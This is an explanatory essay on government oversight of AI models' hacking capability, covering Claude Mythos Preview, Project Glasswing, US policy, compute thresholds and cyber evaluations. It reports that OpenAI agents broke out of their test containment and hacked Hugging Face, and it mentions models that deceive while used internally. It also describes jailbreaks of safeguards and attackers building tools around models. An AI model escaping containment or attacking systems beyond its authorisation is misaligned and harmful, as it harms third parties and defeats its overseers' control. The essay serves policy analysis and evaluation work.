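# Government Oversight of Specific Dangerous AI Capabilities

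## Software hacking by AI and the idea of overseeing one capability

Capability-targeted oversight is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence in which the state acts because a model has reached a measured level of one hazardous capability. A hazardous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if misused. The central example in US policy in 2026 is breaking into computer systems. Under this approach, a model's size, developer and general power do not by themselves trigger government action. Similarly, a food inspector who tests grain for a mould toxin decides whether it can be sold based on the toxin level, regardless of the farm's size.

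Overseeing one capability appeals to people who accept that some AI models need watching but do not want the government to watch all of them. It also requires difficult measurements. The main trial of this approach began in the United States in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans.

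### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using one or more vulnerabilities to break into or damage a system. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, for example in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers.

A programming mistake in Linux might let an ordinary user overwrite memory that only the core of the system should touch. Because Linux shuffles the layout of this memory, the intruder can write to it but doesn't know what the writing will hit. A second mistake elsewhere in the code might let the same user read memory that should be closed to them. Neither flaw is much use alone, but with both, the intruder can read the memory to find the record that holds their own permissions, then overwrite that record and take complete control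 of the machine. This chain of two flaws is an exploit. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who test models for dangerous abilities at Anthropic, use this pairing in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* to explain why attackers have to combine flaws.

A flaw is a zero-day as long as the Linux developers do not know about it. When someone reports it, the developers write a patch, which is corrected code, and the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the patch. Machines without the patch remain vulnerable, and its release can even put them at greater risk for a while, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

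Until recently, a small number of experts found software vulnerabilities and chained them together. In automated vulnerability discovery, an AI system finds the vulnerabilities with little or no human help. Carlini and colleagues put software in a sealed-off computing environment and prompted a model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified places where it might fail, ran the program to check them, and produced either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy filtered out reports of real but trivial bugs.

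### Why attackers and defenders want the same skill

Defenders and attackers both start by reading code to find a mistake in it. A defender then reports the mistake to the software's maintainers, while an attacker keeps it secret.

Building exploits can also help defenders, so oversight cannot cleanly treat finding flaws as defence and building exploits as attack. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have dismissed the flaw from reading the code alone, because standard protections should have stopped anyone from using it. The working exploit showed that those protections did not apply. Someone with hundreds of bug reports to review needs to know which flaws can be exploited despite such protections.

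Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unsupervised, rather than to special training in hacking. The same improvements made the model better at patching software. This complicates any attempt to regulate hacking without affecting the model's other abilities.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends partly on the time frame. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, citing fuzzers, tools that feed a program vast amounts of random input and watch for crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but they are now also a basic tool of defence. In the short run, the team thinks attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. The case for delaying a model's release is that attackers can use a flaw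 on the day it is discovered, while defenders need time to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found nearly all of them without human steering.

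The announcement included three examples, all of which maintainers had already patched. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The third was a chain of several Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

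Carlini and colleagues are more measured in parts of their technical account. They thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit. On Linux, the model could gain higher privileges for a user who already had an account, but several thousand scans produced no successful break-in from outside.

The larger change was in building exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code. In several hundred attempts, it turned them into working exploits twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's outer layer of protection, so these were not complete break-ins. Building exploits also took less expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a system remotely and had a working exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas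 and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and assemble those into a complete one.

Most of this was hard for outsiders to check in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, which would let it prove later that it had the files when it published the fingerprints. As Carlini and colleagues concede, a fingerprint proves nothing about what is in the file. Better evidence comes from outside contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, though Anthropic was paying the contractors.

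Independent testers broadly backed the company. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while it withheld the details. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Schneier was writing about finding flaws and Epoch AI about exploiting them. Exploitation was the main worry behind the limited release.

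Anthropic explained its decision in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, saying that the abilities that made the model valuable for defence could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back. The same document rates catastrophic risk from the model as low overall. Anthropic's decision targeted one capability, but it was not yet oversight, since neither the company's own rulebook nor any published government rule at the time required Anthropic to keep the model off the market.

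As part of the same decision, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven large organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access too. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to run such work.

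Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May 2026, counted more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities across its partners' software. Repairs were much slower. Of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had been patched. This was partly because most of the usual 90-day window for fixes still remained, but some maintainers had also asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic also said that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards against misuse to release a model like this to the public. Such safeguards include filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

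### Ball's test for the role of the state

By then the White House was already informally involved. On 4 May, the AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that Anthropic had apparently asked the White House whether it could give Mythos to a somewhat larger group of infrastructure operators, and the White House had said no. Ball could find no formal process behind the answer and no particular legal authority for it. He summed up US policy on advanced AI as "Just 'cause we said so" and called the result a licensing regime in all but law.

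Ball wanted the government to have a role that is "structured, publicly legible, and clearly bounded". He started from the premise that a model that advances the discovery of vulnerabilities should not be released to the public the day its training ends. But he feared that the government would overreact, partly because governments themselves hack and so, unlike software companies, have a reason to leave some flaws unfixed.

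Ball does not define the three terms individually, but his complaints and proposals make their meaning fairly clear. A *structured* role follows a set procedure in which the evidence and the decision-makers are known. It is *publicly legible* if outsiders can read the rules and work out how they would apply to a given model. It is *clearly bounded* if there are fixed limits on which abilities count, how long a restriction can last and what officials may do in the meantime. Ball would at first limit the role to the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and his proposed tests would set their minimum threshold at the level of the best freely downloadable model. A company could release a new model without delay if it was better at everything except finding vulnerabilities.

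Ball also lists questions that any such scheme has to answer, and they are a good way to check whether a proposal has content:

- On what basis do officials decide that a model is too dangerous to release?
- How long do they hold it back?
- What would make it safe enough?
- Who may use it while the public cannot, and for what?

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed four weeks later, meets only part of this standard. It provides a procedure and a time limit but makes the benchmarking process classified. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed public test of hacking skill could reveal to adversaries what US agencies can detect, but companies cannot plan around a limit they have not seen.

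Anthropic made a demand much like Ball's after the government acted against it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The requirement for technical grounding goes further than Ball's three terms, because a rule can be structured, legible and bounded and still rest on a bad measurement.

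### Events from April to November 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, held it back from general release and founded Project Glasswing.
- 2 June: President Trump signed the order on advanced AI, number 14409 in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
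- 12 June: The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models under export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.
- 1 August: The White House met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but would not disclose the contents, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
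- 1 September: The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the names of participants and the legal basis, as described by Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.
- 15 September: The government had handed over 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly", wrote Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.
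- 30 October: The Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).
- 2 November: News of the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, appeared in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

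## What oversight can be aimed at, and whether one capability can be singled out

Every rule about AI needs a trigger, a condition that places a duty on someone. Lawmakers and policy writers have tried five kinds. The narrowest is the measured level of hacking skill in the US order of June 2026.

| Target | What triggers a duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Someone applies AI to a sensitive decision, such as hiring or lending | Texas bill HB 1709, proposed in 2025 |
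| Companies | A developer spends more than a set sum on AI research | A sample clause from 2025: over $1 billion a year |
| Training compute | Training a model takes more than a set number of calculations | California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024: 10^26 operations |
| Whole models | A developer offers a model that can do a wide range of tasks | The European Union's AI Act |
| Single capabilities | Tests show that a model has reached a set level of one hazardous capability | US Executive Order 14409, a voluntary scheme: cyber capability above a classified threshold |

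### Uses and companies

The case for regulating uses is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose that a rule could address. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with programming. Screening applicants raises worries about discrimination, while legal drafting raises worries about invented facts and clients' secrets. Lawmakers who write one rule for the model have to ignore these differences and rely on technical properties such as size, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and want lawmakers to regulate uses and their effects instead.

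Regulating uses works for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the bank is easy to identify and already has a regulator. It works much less well for hacking. People who use a model to break into computers are already breaking the law, so another rule is unlikely to stop them. Wang and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. This is more promising for hacking, because the chain would include how fast organisations install patches.

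Rules about uses can also burden a lot of harmless activity. The Texas bill would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or other services. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

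Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. An AI company might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems, and testing its models would not reveal either problem. A rule about companies also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is hard when developers keep adjusting and recombining existing ones.

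The main failure of this approach is that dangerous abilities can spread to developers below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. The gap matters for hacking because a cheaper model that matches Claude Mythos Preview a year later will be just as good at breaking into unpatched machines.

The Ball of this paper is the same Dean Ball who, ten months later, proposed a government role limited at first to finding software vulnerabilities. The paper left some room for that in a footnote, which accepts that a trigger based on capabilities might be reasonable once a model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability. The footnote advises caution, though, because experts still disagreed about what such capabilities were and how to recognise them. There was much less to disagree about by May 2026, at least for hacking.

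### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that regulating by capability would be more direct, but objects that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. By then, someone may have stolen it or caused serious harm with it. A company can estimate compute before training starts, so the government can ask for a risk assessment before training and tests afterwards, and in time could require permission to release. Developers below the compute threshold would have no obligations. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need enormous data centres and many specialised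 chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, so a government could deny chips to a developer that broke the rules.

Belfield states that his proposals assume progress will continue to come largely from more compute. If algorithms improve significantly, he writes, the proposals would be "much less motivating".

Algorithms did improve. In September 2024, the month Belfield's paper is dated, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26. Models of this kind also do better when they have longer to work on a problem, but the threshold does not count the operations they use for this because those come after training.

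In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gave more direct evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The operation count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

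This weakens the case for the threshold, but it does not show that the threshold would have missed the models that led to the US review. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on that post that Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, may well be among them. If so, a 10^26 rule would have covered the models that worried the government.

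It might not have covered their successors for long, though. What a model can do depends roughly on its effective compute:

effective compute = number of operations × efficiency of the training method

Nesov supposes that training Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. A developer could then train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold, and any further gain in efficiency would put the model below it. The numbers are guesses, but as long as efficiency improves, developers can train more and more capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

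Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it would cover only a few of the largest models. Since June, Anthropic has instead proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing the change despite that expectation, although McCandlish's explanation also flatters the company.

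A threshold low enough to cover efficient new models also covers old ones that are no longer remarkable. GPT-4, for example, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by Belfield's figures. Limiting the rule to large developers helps, but it also brings back the gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

The compute count can also be disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or operations lost when a training run crashes and restarts. Every answer gives developers a way to stay just below the threshold.

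A government can still use compute to help decide whose models to test. But compute is a poor guide to which of those models can hack, and McCandlish himself argues that regulators should also look at what models can do.

### Whole models or one capability

Rules about whole models cover a model because it is general. The AI Act, for example, places special duties on the providers of models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Such rules are attractive because they put the work on the few companies that build these models and leave everyone else free to use them as they like. Those companies are also in the best position to find and fix dangers that arise during training, which users usually cannot detect.

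It is difficult to decide whether a general model is safe enough. Wang and colleagues contrast such a model with a system built for one task. Testers can give a loan-scoring system old applications with known outcomes and count its mistakes. A general model has no such defined task, so testers measure broad qualities such as reasoning, and the scores are often poor predictors of how the model will do at a real job.

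Singling out one capability gives testers a definite task. If the capability is hacking, they can test whether a model's exploit takes over the target machine, and a second team can run the exploit to check the result. A rule limited to hacking also burdens developers less, because a model that is excellent at chemistry homework but poor at hacking can go on sale without delay. People who want the state to address a specific danger but otherwise stay out of AI development have good reason to prefer this approach.

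Ball and Ramakrishnan identify its main failure, which is that developers have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability in a model if finding one brings legal duties. At present, the public learns most of what it knows about these dangers from the developers. Belfield's point about timing also applies, since a capability has to exist before anyone can measure it.

A government can reduce the first problem by using two triggers. The size of the company or the compute behind a model would determine who must submit to testing, and the test result would determine what happens next. Belfield's compute threshold partly works this way, since a model that crosses it faces more tests and scrutiny rather than a ban. California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed the vetoed bill, has a first trigger of this kind. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, developers that use extremely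 large amounts of compute and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and a report on each model they release. SB 53 has no second trigger, because it does not tell developers how to test or what result would be unacceptable.

With two triggers, a developer cannot avoid duties just by declining to test. It can still test carelessly unless someone else runs or checks the tests. The timing problem also remains for anything that goes wrong before testing, such as the theft of a half-trained model.

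### Whether hacking can be separated from coding

So far we have assumed that a government can single out hacking from other capabilities. Testers can measure it separately, which is enough for a trigger. But it is doubtful that developers can change hacking skill on its own, which they would have to do to remove it from a model and keep all the model's other abilities.

The measurements distinguish between models. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting the Firefox flaws was far larger than the description "a better programmer" would suggest.

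Changing the skill on its own looks much harder if Anthropic's researchers are right that Mythos Preview got it from general improvements rather than special training. Their account is plausible because the work uses ordinary programming abilities. To find a memory flaw in Linux, a model has to trace data through thousands of lines of code, notice where the programmer made an assumption that might be false, run the program to check, and interpret the result. A programmer fixing a crash does all of this too, so training these abilities out of a model would also make it much worse at programming.

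Some parts of hacking may be easier to isolate. For instance, people who build websites have little use for the standard tricks for getting around a particular memory protection. An AI developer could try to leave such material out of the training data, or use *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. But a model with strong general skills might work the tricks out again or look them up.

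To show that it had removed a model's hacking ability, a developer would need to test the model before and after. Hacking scores would have to fall sharply while scores for ordinary coding and patching stayed about the same. The developer would also have to check that a modest amount of further training did not bring the ability back. This check matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can download and retrain them.

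Ball's proposal would let through any model that had improved at everything except finding vulnerabilities. If hacking ability does rise and fall with coding ability, such models may be rare. Each new generation of coding models would then sooner or later cross any fixed threshold for hacking, and oversight of that one capability would end up covering the same models as oversight of advanced AI in general. It would stay narrow only if there were limits on what officials could ask about a covered model and what they could do to it.

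### Removing, blocking and delaying

If a developer removes a dangerous capability, the model can no longer do it for anyone. Blocking a capability leaves it in the model but stops most people from using it, for example with filters that detect requests for exploits. Delay postpones the model's release without changing the model.

The differences show up when something goes wrong, such as a thief copying a model's trained parameters from the company's computers. Removal would still protect the public, at least until the thief retrained the model. The theft would immediately end the protection from a delay, and also from filters, because they run on the company's servers and wouldn't be copied with the parameters.

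Anthropic chose blocking in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Unlike removal, blocking lets a developer give a working exploit to a security team that needs one to judge how serious a flaw is, while refusing an anonymous customer who asks for the same thing. But blocking depends entirely on the safeguards, and Anthropic released Fable 5 eighteen days after saying that no company's safeguards were yet strong enough for such a release.

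The two models also make it unclear what a government should measure. They should be about equally good at hacking without safeguards, but with safeguards Fable 5 should look far less dangerous unless someone finds a jailbreak. A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 became part of the dispute over the export controls, which the Commerce Department applied to both models.

Neither way of measuring is enough by itself. If regulators measure only the underlying model, developers get no credit for safeguards and have less reason to invest in them. If regulators measure only the product the public will use, one jailbreak can invalidate the result. A sensible rule would use the model's ability without safeguards to decide whether it needs special treatment, and then use the strength of the safeguards to decide who may have it.

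Delaying a model's release makes sense when defenders can use the time. Software fits this condition fairly well, because a patch permanently closes the flaw on each machine that installs it. But the model will be just as capable when the delay ends, so the developer will usually need to block some requests after release too.

### Elicitation failure and mitigation failure

Both measurement and blocking can fail. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the first elicitation failure and the second mitigation failure. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Elicitation failure is when it becomes harder for developers to bring out, before release, the abilities that other people will bring out later. Mitigation failure is when it becomes harder for developers to control the dangerous abilities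 they do find. The paper's third term, overhang cost, is the expected harm of having missed an ability.

Goemans and colleagues concentrate on elicitation failure, because people can make a released model more capable without changing it. One way is to give it more computing time. They cite a technique of this kind that let a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

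Another way is to build a better system around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, a program for stepping through other programs to find errors. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day. Outsiders can build such systems too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Once someone has worked out a good design, others can copy it for free.

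A third way is to combine the model with something its developer does not have. An intelligence agency with a stock of undisclosed vulnerabilities could give them to a model and get results that no outside test would have predicted. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is hard to estimate, because the people who hold such material keep it secret, but cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

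Anthropic's researchers ran many parallel copies of Mythos Preview. A single copy with one prompt and a few minutes would presumably have found much less. A hacking score therefore measures a model together with its tools, instructions and budget. If a regulation sets a threshold without specifying these, a developer can stay under it by testing with a small budget. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers work out what an attacker with a given budget could get from a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of its ability.

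If testers may have missed a dangerous capability, officials need a way to test the model again after its release, when better tools exist. If the developer knows about the capability but cannot control it, more testing will not help, and the remaining choices are to restrict the model to trusted users or withhold it. Open-weight models make both problems harder to address, because the developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it, even if a later test finds something worrying.

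Goemans and colleagues want models to be tested before release, but they also want other measures, including rules for the companies that supply models and for the cloud services that run them.

### Dangers that a list of capabilities leaves out

Testing whether a model can hack when asked does not show whether it will hack unasked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A good capability test would have shown in advance that such agents could hack. The surprise was that they attacked a real company, which a list of capabilities does not cover.

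A rule that applies at release would also have come too late, because the agents did the damage during a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar concern about models that a company uses only internally. A model that tends to deceive might help train its successor or monitor the company's security without ever being released. They also warn that two models can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone.

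Defenders of capability-targeted oversight can partly answer that a model's abilities limit its misconduct. A model that cannot break into a secure system cannot do so against instructions either. A very low score on a hacking test therefore gives some reassurance about both deliberate misuse by people and misconduct by the model. The test no longer gives that reassurance for models that pass the threshold, which are the ones people worry about.

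A narrow rule can be combined with broader ones. A government can restrict models that are very good at hacking and also require large developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers or publish their safety plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this kind of combination, though they want rules about companies to come first. California is building the broader kind of rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. In November 2026 the state also announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

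Broad rules also have gaps. SB 53 was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to IT之家, McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. If that is right, the law missed a serious case of misconduct because compute was a poor measure of danger. A rule requiring a report whenever an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, whatever the model's size, would have covered the attack.

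The combination also depends on people interpreting the narrow test correctly. A hacking test measures only hacking ability, so a developer that advertises a pass as government approval of the model's safety would be claiming much more than anyone had measured.

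## Measuring a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws

A cyber evaluation gives an AI model a series of hacking tasks in a controlled computer environment and counts how many it completes. Judging the model's danger to a hospital or a bank from that count is much harder, because the count's relevance depends on how closely the tasks resemble a real attack and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability.

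### How testers run a cyber evaluation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two sets of tasks. The first is capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. These have four levels of difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at the expert level. The second is cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must work its way from machine to machine.

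The testers then give the model tools. A language model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, or scaffold, that runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The testers also limit how much text the model can process, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI has allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier puzzles, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for the ranges. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the limit.

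Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, because refusals would hide its abilities. They also test with the safeguards on to see how well the developer has blocked those abilities. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try more than once.

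A puzzle is simple to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. On a range, testers also count the steps completed. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Puzzle scores also vary. AISI first gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert puzzles, but a later comparison, described by the news site The Decoder, put it at 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. The gap between the two models was within the margin of error, so a rule that depended on a few percentage points would be decided partly by chance.

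Finally, someone has to judge from the score how dangerous the model is, and there is no formula for that. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

### Finding, proving, exploiting and attacking

"Hacking skill" covers several abilities, and the same model can be good at one and poor at another.

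| Ability | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | The model reports a real flaw and a reviewer confirms it | Anthropic's scans of open-source software |
| Proving that the flaw is exploitable | The model shows that an attacker could reach the flaw and gain something from it despite the usual protections | The early stages of ExploitBench |
| Building a working exploit | The exploit gives the attacker control of the program or machine | The Firefox test of Mythos Preview |
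| Attacking a network | The model starts with limited access and reaches a goal several machines away | AISI's cyber ranges |

The US testing body CAISI uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks, to measure how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a finished exploit. Partial progress matters because, in Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4.6 could almost never exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox.

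It is hard to test fairly how well models find flaws. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes an experiment by the consultancy Booz Allen in which models scored near the maximum on a flaw that the testers had planted, but all nine scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large, widely used piece of software. Anthropic, by contrast, reported thousands of zero-days. The difference may partly be because Booz Allen tested for one particular flaw, whereas Anthropic counted any flaw its model found anywhere. Booz Allen's test is closer to the task of a spy with a single target, while Anthropic's is closer to that of a criminal who will attack any vulnerable system.

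A model can also attack a network without finding new flaws, since many real networks contain old ones that nobody has patched. So a government threshold for "vulnerability discovery" could miss a model that is mediocre at finding zero-days but very good at moving through badly maintained networks.

The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested models on real systems in an evaluation called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

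### Results on the British ranges

AISI updated its April results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which no earlier model had done. The model's name had not changed, so a regulator who had approved "Mythos Preview" on the April results would have relied on tests of a weaker version.

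Both ranges are small networks without active defences. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its machines run automated protection. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak route, but AISI planted none in this one. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, and they received no instructions for doing so.

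GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated fault cut off the twelfth (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some headlines, such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

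The models' approach may matter more than their times. They treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

On OpenAI's danger scale, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can either build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated Critical for hacking. AISI says its results support the rating. They mainly support the criterion about new attacks, because success on one simulated network cannot show that a model can exploit many real systems.

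### From a simulated network to a defended one

Several features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had no security team to notice intruders and shut them out. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued since September. Zorz also reports that a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal services without breaking in first, as they should have had to. AISI treats this as if the attacker already had a foothold, and plans to test attacks with and without that foothold separately in the next version.

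Other differences could make attacking Zero Energy easier or harder than attacking a real company. Zero Energy lacks a real company's cloud services and users, which would give an attacker more ways in but also more to navigate. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns stealth. A median run of 15 hours would give an alert security team many chances to notice the attack, and the models were not penalized for being noisy. Zero Energy therefore does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could stay hidden on a live network or keep its access there. AISI also did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker, who could steer it past the points where it gets stuck.

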